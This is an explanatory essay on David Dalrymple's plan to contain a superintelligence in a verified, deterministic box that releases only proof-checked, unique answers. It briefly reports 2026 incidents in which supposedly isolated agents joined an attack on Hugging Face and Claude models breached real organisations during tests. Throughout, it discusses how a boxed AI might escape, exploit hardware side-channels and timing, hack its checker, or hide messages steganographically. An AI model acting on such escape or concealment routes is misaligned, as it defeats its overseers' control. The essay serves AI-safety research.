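# David Dalrymple's Proposal for a Boxed Superintelligence That Gives Unique, Verified Answers

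## The proposal and the box

AI boxing, or AI containment, means running a possibly dangerous AI system in a computing environment that restricts what the system can observe and affect. Writers on the subject usually have in mind a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, whose goals its builders cannot vouch for. A well-known difficulty is that a superintelligence is useless if it outputs nothing, so its operators have to let something out, such as a drug design or the control program for a power grid. The system chooses that output, and it may choose a design whose unimportant details encode a message, or a text that persuades its reader to open the box.

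David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, led the Safeguarded AI research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for almost three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). He proposes to let out only answers that a trusted program has checked against a formal statement of the question. If the question has exactly one correct answer, the system inside has no choice to make and so nowhere to put a message. The procedure runs in four steps:

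1. People write a formal question, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than they are. The question takes the form of a specification, a statement that an answer must satisfy and that a program can check. It refers to a world-model, a formal description of the relevant part of the world.
2. An untrusted superintelligent system searches for an answer inside the box. The answer is usually a policy, meaning a rule (here a fairly small neural network) that maps observations to actions.
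3. A small program, the checker, tests the answer against the specification, with the help of a proof that the system has to supply.
4. If the answer passes, the operators release it and nothing else. If it fails, nothing leaves the box.

Dalrymple developed the proposal over about two years, in posts and comments on internet forums. On 12 December 2022 he published *Side-channels* (2022), a brief post on what a system inside a computation can and cannot find out about the outside. He published the wider design later that month in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), published on 26 August 2023, pairs thirteen problems with the solutions he hopes for. The box comes up mainly under problem 8, that a superintelligence can hack the software supervising it, and problem 12, that it might work out its situation and smuggle itself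 out. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of approaches that rest on guarantees of this sort. In a comment beneath the paper's announcement, Dalrymple conceded that a malicious system in the box could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of engineering designs, then give a valid proof that the designs meet their safety specifications. He gave his fullest reply to that worry, the argument from unique answers, in a comment on 4 October 2024.

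In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the Open Agency Architecture post saying that the plans for Safeguarded AI had made the draft largely outdated, though he still considered the newer programme an open agency architecture. When a reader of the 2023 list remarked that the mathematics looked unfinished, Dalrymple agreed. He described the whole proposal as a research agenda with a story about how the results would fit together, and gave it about a 30 percent chance of working in time.

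The architecture determines what goes in the box by separating three jobs that a single large model would otherwise do together: modelling the world (and eliciting what people want from it), planning against that model, and acting in real time. People are supposed to understand the world-model about as well as they understand existing science, but nobody has to understand the planning. When a commenter asked where the dangerous cleverness would sit, Dalrymple replied that modelling would mostly consolidate existing science, while planning, which he equates with engineering, needs ingenuity much faster than a human's. The superintelligent search is therefore part of planning and runs inside the box. The policy it produces then acts in the world. If the search finds no policy good enough to pass, the result is, in Dalrymple's phrase, "a flop rather than a foom", foom being slang for runaway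 growth in an AI system's power.

### Side-channels in and out

A side-channel is an unintended path by which information enters or leaves a computation. Security engineers mostly worry about information leaking out. Computers give off heat, sound and electromagnetic fields that vary with what they compute, and *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier, 2024) reports research in which the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs picked up such emissions. The signal was still present in compressed recordings of internet calls, so an eavesdropper did not need to be near the machine or run code on it.

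Dalrymple accepts the usual conclusion about information leaving the computation. He writes in *Side-channels* that everything that happens in a physical machine tends to radiate information, and that distance is the best defence, though far from a perfect one. His claim is about information entering the computation from the world. Someone outside a computer who wants its secrets can use any instrument that physics allows, such as a microphone, a very accurate clock, or electrodes on the memory bus. Something that exists only as part of a mathematical function has no instruments, only the function's inputs and whatever it can infer from them.

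Let *x* stand for everything the operators supply, including the program, its starting parameters and its data, and let *w* stand for everything else about the world. A deterministic computation passes through a series of states *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. The first state is fixed by *x*, and each later state follows from the one before, so every state is a function of *x* alone, *sₜ* = *gₜ*(*x*). If two worlds supply the same *x*, the computation runs identically in both, however else they differ, and so does any reasoning the system carries out. The run can therefore correlate with *w* only through *x*, which information theory writes as I(*sₜ*; *w* | *x*) = 0.

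In Dalrymple's picture, the same function is presumably being computed in many places across a multiverse, and the system can use only its inputs to work out which one it is in. The one exception he allows is that the system might conclude that whoever is running it has at least a certain amount of computing power. In a footnote he doubts even that, because the people running it could be taking shortcuts that the system has no information about.

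The result is mathematically sound and close to trivial, but two qualifications matter in practice, and Dalrymple attaches a condition to each. The result holds only for a function that the machine computes *correctly*, and it does not limit what a capable reasoner can extract from *x* itself.

Dalrymple says the inputs should reveal nothing particular about our world. His test is whether the same data would be just as likely in an alternate universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early model of the atom that has since been superseded. Self-play in the board game Go passes easily, because the system gets the rules and plays against itself, and the rules contain no information about virology. Dalrymple suspects that this is why many people feel that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would stay harmless however strong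 it became. His other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. It would be more useful to an engineer, but he acknowledges that it adds some risk.

The code must run in a sandbox, a confined environment with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access, or source of randomness. Machine learning uses random numbers everywhere, but a program can generate adequate ones from a fixed starting number, which becomes part of *x*. The ban on randomness excludes only numbers that depend on the physical state of the machine.

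Dalrymple argues that if both conditions hold, a lab could prevent an AI built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. He does not expect either condition to hold by default.

### What the box consists of

The 2023 list turns the argument into engineering measures, the first of which is verified isolation. Before anyone trains a model large enough to pose a serious accident risk, Dalrymple wants the computing environment to be formally verified, meaning that its builders have a mathematical proof that the software does what its specification requires. The verification has to come first because a model could in principle attack its surroundings during training, well before anyone asks it a question. The programs that check the system's answers run inside the same environment and must also be verified.

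Dalrymple believes that an unhackable isolation environment has been shown to be possible by HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that built hack-resistant software for vehicles such as drones. HACMS is a fair precedent for the principle but a weaker one for the scale, because a drone's control software is tiny next to the software and hardware of a cluster that trains large neural networks. Dalrymple says that scaling up would take a large amount of engineering, but he is confident that the effort would succeed if somebody made it.

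Dalrymple proposes deterministic execution to guard against input side-channels. Blockchains already rely on it. Every computer in the network must get exactly the same result from the programs known as smart contracts, or their records would not match. Developers have therefore built fully deterministic runtimes, for reasons unrelated to AI. Determinism is harder in machine learning, because the work is spread over many graphics processors and the order in which they finish can change the result. Forcing a fixed order makes some processors wait for others. Dalrymple argues in *Side-channels* that large training runs already avoid this kind of disorder to keep communication efficient, and that a lab that cared "even a little bit" could have determinism with no noticeable loss of performance. He offers no measurements for that last claim. He also warns that standard sandboxing products are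 inadequate because they are not built to be deterministic.

The remaining measures control information leaving the box. Strict control over access to the hardware is meant to prevent anyone from helping the system escape. For example, a radio signal leaking from a processor does no harm if no receiver is within range. Zeroization, the automatic erasure of a machine's memory when someone tampers with it, guards against intruders who break into the data centre to steal the system. Limits on the complexity of the released plans are meant to leave too little room for a hidden message.

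The last measure is cryptographic boxing, which Dalrymple treats as optional. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If a superintelligence ran in that form, anyone who picked up stray signals from the machine would get only ciphertext. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on an earlier suggestion by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that such a box might let people extract a friendly AI from an unfriendly one. Computing on encrypted data takes far longer than computing on plain data. Dalrymple thinks that the other measures are "roughly sufficient" and that civilisation could wait for cryptographic boxing to become practical if it wanted extra protection. The operators would still have to decrypt the answer to use it, so encryption protects against leaks outside the approved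 output but not against a message within it.

Dalrymple notes in *Side-channels* that timing information reaches everywhere the outputs do. A system that can influence how long its search takes can influence when the answer appears, and an observer could learn something from the delay. This leak deserves more attention than it gets, and no measure in the 2023 list specifically addresses it. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule would prevent most of it, with few drawbacks.

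### Objections from the hardware

Readers of *Side-channels* who knew about computers objected to the word "correctly". Real processors are not mathematical functions, and these readers described ways a processor might behave differently from one.

One commenter argued that even deterministic code reveals the machine it runs on. Computers round fractional numbers to a limited precision, and the pattern of rounding errors can reveal the size of the numbers the hardware handles, or how it split a long sum between processors. A system that noticed such patterns might guess the machine's architecture, and then its weaknesses. Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic is probably natural to computers anywhere, so the system would learn little about Earth from finding it. Human engineers, he noted, began with decimal machines such as ENIAC and then all moved to binary. He guessed that at least 10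 percent of alien computers would share one of the odder details of the standard number format. He agreed that the sandbox should filter out another detail, which varies between manufacturers. The commenter was not satisfied, because every such design decision reveals a few bits of information and these accumulate.

Both have a point, but the objection doesn't affect the theorem. The number format is part of the function's definition, so it is part of *x*. *x* therefore contains both the data the operators meant to provide and every convention built into the arithmetic and the code. An honest audit of the inputs would have to cover all of that.

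The other line of attack concerns hardware faults. Processors have bugs, memory chips misbehave when they get hot, and cosmic rays flip bits. Spectre, a well-known family of processor flaws, has already let sandboxed programs read data they were never meant to see. Dalrymple answers that Spectre attacks depend on clocks and other nondeterministic services that ordinary sandboxes provide, and that without them this kind of spying would be "robustly impossible". A commenter called the argument a bit circular. A program can learn nothing from outside if every source of nondeterminism is gone, but one overlooked source, such as a hardware fault that depends on timing, might serve as a crude clock and make these attacks possible again. Dalrymple doubted that any known exploit would break the kind of deterministic execution that smart contracts already use. That is a reasonable bet, but it gives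 less assurance about unknown exploits, which a superintelligence would be looking for.

Dalrymple says that an attacker inside the training run probably gets zero bits from random memory errors, because they are so rare. He cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours in high-performance computing clusters, and he estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.0002 expected faults per training run, and the two high figures give 0.06. Even in the worst case, about 94 runs out of 100 would have no fault.

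The estimate is fragile. GPT-3 is small by present standards, and the expected number of faults in a run a hundred times as long would be between 0.02 and 6. The estimate also assumes that "device" means the same thing in both figures. If the study counted memory chips while the training estimate counted processors with, for example, fifty chips each, the range for GPT-3 itself becomes 0.01 to 3. Neither correction weakens the conclusion much, because Dalrymple has a second argument that does not depend on the count. Bits flipped by cosmic rays are about as random as bits can be, and no algorithm can amplify them into knowledge of life on Earth. This argument is better than the first, but it covers only faults that strike at random, not faults that a program could learn to provoke.

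Dalrymple grants that no engineering is free of faults. He still recommends strong error correction, mostly for reliability, because the worst accident he can think of is a flipped bit that reverses the sign of something in an AI system's goals. He says he would "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could not learn any virology through side-channels if the lab training it made a decent effort at determinism. That bet covers only a specialised system with carefully chosen data, while the box in his proposal is supposed to hold a superintelligence.

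### The conditions against present practice

No leading AI developer meets either condition. Developers train their most capable models on enormous quantities of human writing, which is very different from the data produced by Go self-play. In 2022 Dalrymple named three such datasets, two drawn largely from web text and one from YouTube, and called them "uh, not careful". Training on them stores information about psychology and virology in a model's parameters before anyone puts the model in a sandbox, so that information is present in every computation that uses the model. Developers also give these models tools, such as web browsers and code execution, and many of those tools include a clock and a network connection.

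Two cases from 2026 show how far practice is from Dalrymple's proposal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations from misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The cases do not refute the proposal, because neither environment was a box of Dalrymple's kind, since the agents had been trained on human text and had tools and a route to the internet.

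Some of the gap is a matter of choice, and funding is available to close it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets include the containment of AI agents.

However, the Open Agency Architecture cannot fully meet the condition on inputs either, because planning for the real world requires facts about it. Someone who wants a better chip factory has to tell the planner how existing factories work and what equipment is for sale, and hardly any of that would be the same in a universe of organosilicon octopuses. The architecture's planner also receives a world-model that may cover everything from quantum chemistry to the atmosphere, which makes the input *x* very large.

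Dalrymple's design uses a weaker version of the condition. *An Open Agency Architecture* specifies that the world-model is the planner's only source of information. People must have reviewed the model's contents, and it should stay largely agnostic about human behaviour. In a comment on the 2023 list, he says that if somebody added a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, the resulting policies would be likely to argue with people and persuade them. He classes that as misuse, to be handled by governance. Deterministic execution is still useful under the weaker condition. A planner whose world-model includes a good deal of chemistry still has no information about who its operators are or what happened to its last answer, unless someone adds it to the model. But it may well have enough information to design something harmful, and the box cannot distinguish a harmful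 design from a useful one.

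## Answers that carry a proof

Dalrymple relies on the checker to tell harmful designs from useful ones. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems* on 28 August 2023, he described the only kind of argument his architecture would accept from a superintelligence. The system must show that its plan, in the form of a much smaller policy network, satisfies the specification when combined with the model of "an Earth-like situation". An essay on why the plan is wise does not have that form, so the checker would reject it.

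The specification is a formula in probabilistic linear temporal logic, or pLTL. Linear temporal logic describes how a system behaves over time. It starts from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the reservoir is full", and combines them with operators such as "next" and "until". Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, give the full grammar, in which "eventually" and "always" are shorthand for combinations of the other operators. The probabilistic version adds a minimum probability. For example:

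P≥0.98 [ ¬unsafe U target ]

This formula means that the system has at least a 98 percent chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. For a power grid after a storm, the target might be full supply, and an unsafe state might be any with an overloaded line.

Dalrymple suggests a 98 percent probability of success as a reasonable threshold, and he wants the planner to get no credit for exceeding it. In an uncertain world, a planner can always make success slightly more likely by gaining power, so a planner that had to maximise the probability would have a reason to take control of anything that might interfere.

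### Why nobody has to trust the searcher

Finding an answer can be very hard even when checking it is easy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple gives the example of the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. The equation is short but hard to solve. However, a program can check a candidate solution by substituting it into the equation and measuring the error. The candidate could come from an untrusted neural network, because the error doesn't depend on where the candidate came from.

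Proof certificates work the same way. Write C(*s*, *a*, *c*) for the checker, which takes a specification *s*, an answer *a* and a certificate *c*. Its builders have to prove one fact about it, which logicians call soundness:

For all *s*, *a* and *c*: if C(*s*, *a*, *c*) accepts, then *a* satisfies *s*.

The statement covers every possible certificate, including any that a hostile superintelligence designed to deceive. The searcher's intelligence affects only whether and how quickly it finds a valid certificate.

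Branch-and-bound, one of the methods Dalrymple wants to use, is an example. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a power line won't overheat under any conditions in a given range. The program divides the range into pieces and calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the temperature for each piece. If a limit is too high to rule out overheating, the program divides that piece again. Heuristics choose where to divide. Bad or malicious choices can waste time, but they can't make a false limit pass, because the checker redoes the arithmetic for every piece.

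A superintelligence that cannot prove a false statement might still find a bug that makes the checker accept one. Dalrymple therefore requires formal verification of the checker too. He argues that this doesn't start an infinite regress, because people can verify a checker by hand in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, a program in which a person builds a proof and the machine confirms each step. People still have to trust a small body of code, its axioms and the hardware it runs on.

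### A certificate worked through

Dalrymple expects to need a new language for certificates, in which a trained neural network can serve as a step in an argument. His example is the reach-avoid supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) to prove that a policy reaches a target and avoids danger on the way, in a system with random disturbances.

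The certificate is a continuous function *V* that assigns a number to every state, roughly a measure of how much danger the system is in. For a required probability *p* below 1, it must meet four conditions:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed amount ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* after one step is lower by at least ε.

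If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least *p*, however long that takes.

For *p* = 0.98, the unsafe level is 1/0.02 = 50. Suppose a system starts at *V* = 1 and takes a single step, which either reaches the target, where *V* = 0, or fails, where *V* = 50. If the step fails with probability 0.015, the expected value of *V* is 0.985 × 0 + 0.015 × 50 = 0.75. That is lower than 1, so the policy passes. If it fails with probability 0.03, the expected value is 1.5 and the policy does not pass. At exactly 0.02 the expected value is 1, no lower than at the start, so the test rejects the policy even though it meets the 98 percent requirement. The test never passes a policy that falls short of the requirement.

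A gambling example shows why the conditions are sufficient. A gambler starts with £1, plays only games with unfavourable odds, and never goes into debt. The chance that he ever holds £50 is at most 1 in 50, since otherwise his expected holdings would exceed the £1 he started with. *V* behaves like the gambler's money, so it reaches the unsafe level with a probability of at most 2 percent. The system also can't go on forever without reaching either the target or the unsafe level, because *V* falls by at least ε on average at every step. It therefore reaches the target with a probability of at least 98 percent.

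The certificate turns a question about an unlimited future into a question about a single step from each state. There are still infinitely many states, so Žikelić and colleagues lay a grid over them and test a slightly stricter condition at the grid points:

E[*V*(next state)] < *V*(current state) − τ*K*

Here τ is the spacing of the grid, and *K* limits how much the quantities can change between neighbouring points. If the stricter condition is true at every grid point, the original one is true everywhere in between.

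The researchers trained the policy and *V* together as two small neural networks. A verifier checked the result, and any point where a condition failed went back into training. On three simple tasks, the highest probabilities they could verify were 93.3 percent for a two-dimensional system, 92.1 percent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 percent for avoiding collisions.

In a second experiment, they started from poorly trained policies. When they trained only *V*, they found no valid certificate for any of the three tasks. When they trained the policy as well, they certified 96.7 percent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 percent for avoiding collisions, but still failed on the pendulum. None of these figures reaches 98 percent. The experiment also suggests that the searcher has to look for policies that are easy to prove things about, rather than find a good policy and prove it safe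 afterwards.

### Scaling to real systems

A grid with 100 points along each dimension has 10,000 points for a system with two variables and 10²⁰ for one with ten. A commenter on the 2023 list raised a more general version of this problem. Existing model checkers, programs that test whether a system satisfies a temporal formula, first build a finite table of states and transitions. The commenter did not believe this could work for a model of the world, even in principle. The operators could stop when the computing budget ran out and miss some states, or merge similar states and lose precision.

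Dalrymple agreed that merging states is essential and that a tighter bound takes more computing time, but he disagreed that merging makes the result unreliable. In interval abstraction, each merged state has a range of probabilities that covers every original state inside it. Suppose the chance of failure across a group of states runs from 0.5 to 3 percent. The checker assumes 3 percent, so it guarantees a 97 percent chance of success and rejects the policy if the specification requires 98 percent. Splitting the group might give a tighter range and allow the policy to pass. If the computing budget runs out first, the policy stays in the box.

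This is a good answer to the worry about safety, but it leaves a large doubt about usefulness, because a box that never releases a policy is perfectly safe but useless. Dalrymple told the commenter that he doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and that powerful AI will have to guide the search for certificates. But he thinks the hardest part is the framework for building the world-model out of smaller models, and he wants researchers to work on that first.

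The evidence on whether verification can scale is mixed. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explainer by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, reports that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But Kolly and Segerie add that model checking of trained agents worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. Verifying an agent is harder because the proof has to cover how the network and its surroundings affect each other over many steps.

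*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same difficulty, reporting that existing controllers, especially deep neural networks, often fail to achieve high certified probabilities and that engineers retrain them repeatedly with little guidance on what to improve. Abate and colleagues write that the usual ways of constructing supermartingales scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces.

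Abate and colleagues offer a possible way around this. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, and in doing so it already estimates a value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state. Abate and colleagues prove that if the designer chooses the rewards in a certain way, and the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, then subtracting the value function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The theorem also covers continuous state spaces, but their experiments used a small grid world. Real tasks seldom allow success with probability 1, and the result does not yet provide certificates for lower probabilities such as 98 percent.

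### Between the model and the world

A valid certificate proves something about the world-model, but the policy will act in the real world. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Dalrymple that the method seemed to move his uncertainty from whether to trust the AI system to whether to trust the world-model.

Dalrymple replied that it is better for the uncertainty to be in the model. The best scientific theories are short, while the best engineering designs, such as a graphics processor, have billions of parts. The proof that a design is safe may be incomprehensibly long, but it rests on scientific assumptions that the research community can just about audit. He believes science already has the right answers at the scale of human infrastructure, because physicists have tested their theories far beyond the range of energies and lengths in a power grid. A model that can't forecast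 the weather in 15 years might still support a proof that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 percent.

Kolly and Segerie were less confident, because much of what people know is not in a form that a computer can use, and simulating even one room molecule by molecule is infeasible. They also found it unclear how much of the biosphere and human society the model would have to cover. Dalrymple agreed with them that building the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

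Part of his answer is to use many models at once. The world-model would contain a set *M* of probability distributions, and a policy would have to satisfy the specification under every one of them:

min over *m* in *M* of P*ₘ*(specification) ≥ 0.98

The guarantee then applies if any member of the set describes reality well enough. This helps with uncertainties scientists know about, but not with effects nobody thought to include. A larger set also makes it harder for any useful policy to pass.

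The gap between the model and reality is more dangerous when the searcher is hostile. When a human engineer works from a slightly wrong model, the design is usually unrelated to the error, but a superintelligence could look for a design that is safe in the model and harmful in reality. The box provides some protection, because a system that knows the world only through the model can't compare the two. It could still work out from the model where the model must be wrong. Dalrymple suspects, but has not shown, that few errors can be found this way and that known data leave most open questions in physics undetermined. The protection also disappears if the searcher learned about the world during training, as today's leading models do.

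The specification can also be wrong. In its programme thesis of May 2026, ARIA notes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple's strategy is to specify the absence of a catastrophe, plus a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and leave the rest of human values aside. Kolly and Segerie report his comparison with music, in which someone who understands nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

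In the interview he applies the same idea to pandemics. It is hard to prove that a genetic sequence is not a virus, but it may be possible to prove that the robots in a factory make only masks. The examples work because each hazard has a simple physical description, which many catastrophes lack. According to the 2023 list, even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify.

The gap is smallest for software, where the program is itself a formal object and the model has to describe little more than a processor. ARIA reports that in the US HACMS programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Physical infrastructure is harder, and a specification that covers the whole Earth is much harder still. To safeguard physical systems after release,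 ARIA's thesis adds a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model, and a backup controller.

### Persuasion

Mass manipulation is one of the hardest catastrophes to describe formally. A commenter on the 2023 list asked how a specification could rule out AI systems that argue people into madness. Checking whether an argument misleads people seems to require a full account of human values or of good philosophical reasoning.

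Dalrymple answered that the checker never has to judge such an argument. Before the search begins, people settle every question about what *should* happen as they draft the specification. The superintelligence makes only a factual claim, that a certain policy satisfies a certain formula in a certain model. This deals well with the danger of the superintelligence talking its overseers into something, since they never read an argument from it.

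The released policy could still manipulate people once it was running. As well as keeping the model largely agnostic about human behaviour, Dalrymple wants to penalise a policy for any divergence from the status quo, meaning the course events would take if no powerful AI system acted. A policy might reduce that penalty by managing people so that they stayed on course. But the model assigns no definite probabilities to how people respond, so influencing them might not work as intended. He concludes that the surest way to limit the worst-case divergence is to leave people alone.

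The commenter asked how anyone would define divergence. Everything a powerful system does has knock-on effects, so the measure has to permit those and still forbid propaganda. Another reader suggested that short time limits would make a plan less likely to change people's values as a side effect. The commenter's question is serious because a measure loose enough to ignore small knock-on effects might also ignore a slight shift in the opinions of millions of people.

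### The programme and its founder in 2026

When ARIA published its original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, it hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It expected such demonstrations to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the phase of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to train specialised models, and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to fund specialised ones. By May 2026, ARIA also considered international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had made cybersecurity the programme's first application. The programme is due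 to end in late 2027, but ARIA is still taking proposals in quarterly cycles, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026.

In April 2026, ARIA announced that Dalrymple had handed over his role as Programme Director to Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start. ARIA appoints its directors for fixed terms, usually three years. Dalrymple chose to stay on as a technical adviser. On his LessWrong profile, under the name davidad, he is now listed as "formerly Programme Director".

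Dalrymple still thinks the approach is technically feasible, as he told The Cognitive Revolution, but he no longer expects the world to adopt it. In 2022 he estimated that it would take five to ten years, so it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. He now says it would already have to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

The original plan also assumed that every developer with enough computing power would agree to use the method. Dalrymple dropped that assumption after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a large project to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for advanced chips. He argues that the prospect of success makes a joint slowdown unattractive to China's leaders, even if the project eventually fails.

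Dalrymple now expects both rogue AI systems and a large number of well-intentioned ones. The proof tools would let the well-intentioned systems prove things to each other and cooperate against the rogue ones. This is a considerable change from the original proposal, which did not require any AI system to be trustworthy. The tools are at an early stage. He expected a thesis of several hundred pages on the theory of world-models to appear in September 2026, and usable software by the end of 2027. Programmers have begun work on Kolm, a database that checks very large proofs piece by piece as many AI systems build them together. It will be able to exchange results with Lean.

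AI systems have since improved at writing formal proofs. ARIA's thesis cites two 2025 papers on systems that learned to do this through reinforcement learning, and one of the systems reached the level of mathematical olympiads. But Dalrymple's method needs proofs about models that nobody has written yet, whereas olympiad problems are short statements in a language that already exists.

AI has advanced further at writing software than at proving it correct. ARIA cites a test published in April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, but the code came without a proof. The effort needed to prove a system correct has historically grown steeply with the system's size, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this. As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading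 candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

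## Questions with exactly one answer

A superintelligence could give a valid proof that a bridge design is safe and still hide a message in details that the specification leaves open, such as the order of the parts list, the spacing of the rivets or the last digits of the measurements.

In his reply of 4 October 2024, posted as davidad, Dalrymple begins with what he considers the easiest case, in which the operators ask for an answer that is provably correct and unique. In that case, he writes, "there is clearly no space for steganography" (hiding a message in ordinary-looking output).

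The argument has three premises. A system can send a message only by making its output depend on the message. The checker releases only outputs that satisfy the specification. Exactly one output satisfies it. So a system trying to signal "attack" and a system trying to signal "wait" must produce the same output to get it released, and a reader can't tell which system produced it.

Write *S* for the set of acceptable answers and |*S*| for the number of answers in it. By choosing among them, the system can distinguish at most |*S*| messages, so the leakage per answer is at most

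log₂|*S*| bits.

If a question has eight acceptable answers, the boxed system can convey at most 3 bits by choosing among them. Two acceptable answers allow 1 bit, and one allows log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The limit depends only on the number of acceptable answers, whatever their length. A unique answer could fill a thousand pages without conveying anything from the system, because the question already determined every character.

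The uniqueness argument only requires counting the valid answers to a question, so nobody has to recognise a hidden message. The reader Dalrymple was answering had suggested that a filter should be able to catch any message an outsider could interpret, but that filter would have to be at least as good at spotting messages as the cleverest recipient.

Correctness and uniqueness need separate proofs. Suppose the operators ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 15. One multiplication confirms that "3, 5" is correct, but "5, 3" is also correct, so the system could convey one bit of information by choosing between them. If the operators ask instead for the prime factors in ascending order, "3, 5" is the only answer, because a theorem guarantees that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation. For a number hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can be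 extremely hard, but checking them is quick and the theorem still applies, whereas few practical questions have a theorem that guarantees a single answer.

### Tiebreakers

Dalrymple does not explain in his comment how to turn a question with many answers into a question with one. The obvious way is to use ranked tiebreakers: the operators keep only the answers that do best on a first criterion, apply a second criterion to those, and so on. The last criterion has to be a total order, such as alphabetical order, so that it never ties two different answers. If the list of candidates is finite and not empty, exactly one answer comes first.

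In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2010), used two tiebreakers of this kind. He wanted the shortest proof of a theorem and, if several proofs tied for shortest, the one that came first alphabetically.

For example, each corner of a square might need to be coloured blue, green or red, with corners joined by a side having different colours. If the top left and bottom right corners match, there are 3 ways to colour them and 2 choices for each of the other two corners, which makes 12 colourings. If they differ, there are 6 ways to colour them and both remaining corners must take the third colour, which makes 6 more. The total is 18, so a system that may submit any correct colouring can convey up to 4.17 bits through its choice.

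Suppose the first tiebreaker is to use as few colours as possible. Six of the 18 colourings use only two colours, the minimum, so the leakage falls to 2.58 bits. The second tiebreaker is alphabetical order, reading clockwise from the top left. It leaves one colouring (blue, green, blue, green), so there is no leakage.

The only answer that meets the specification may still be harmful, because requiring a unique answer removes the solver's choice but doesn't correct the specification. Christiano warned that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity, in which case a solver with no influence over the choice of cure would still deliver a lethal one.

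A badly chosen tiebreaker can add to the danger, because choosing the answer with the most or least of something makes the superintelligence optimise for it. For example, a tiebreaker that favoured the plan most likely to succeed would bring back the incentive to gain power that Dalrymple's 98 percent threshold is meant to remove.

Rules based on length or alphabetical order tend to select answers at the edge of what the specification allows, though they look safer. If a steel plate may be from 10 to 20 millimetres thick, a rule that puts the smallest number first always gives 10. A small error in the specification would do the most damage at that edge, so the engineers would have to build a safety margin into the specification itself.

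### Normalization

Dalrymple's second case is a question whose answers have symmetries, meaning that some answers differ in form but act identically in use. For example, reordering a parts list changes the file but not the parts listed. He would handle such cases by sorting and other kinds of normalization, which replace every answer in such a group (an equivalence class) with the same representative.

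Suppose the names of the colours in the puzzle don't matter, only which corners match. The 18 colourings then fall into three classes of six. In one class both pairs of opposite corners match, and in each of the other two only one pair does. A normalizing program could rename the colours in order of appearance, so that the first is always blue, the second green and the third red. If the system submits red, blue, red, green, the program releases blue, green, blue, red. The system can now choose only the class, which conveys at most 1.58 bits. Requiring the fewest colours leaves one class, and the naming rule turns every colouring in it into blue, green, blue, green.

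The policies that Dalrymple wants from the box also have symmetries, because they are usually neural networks. Neurons within a hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of 100 different neurons has 100! possible orders, so the choice of order can encode about 525 bits, or 65 characters of plain text. Sorting the neurons by their weights fixes the order, so it can no longer carry any information.

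However, sorting does not change the weights themselves, and two networks with different weights may behave identically. No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. Comparing small networks with finitely many inputs is possible in principle but may take far too long.

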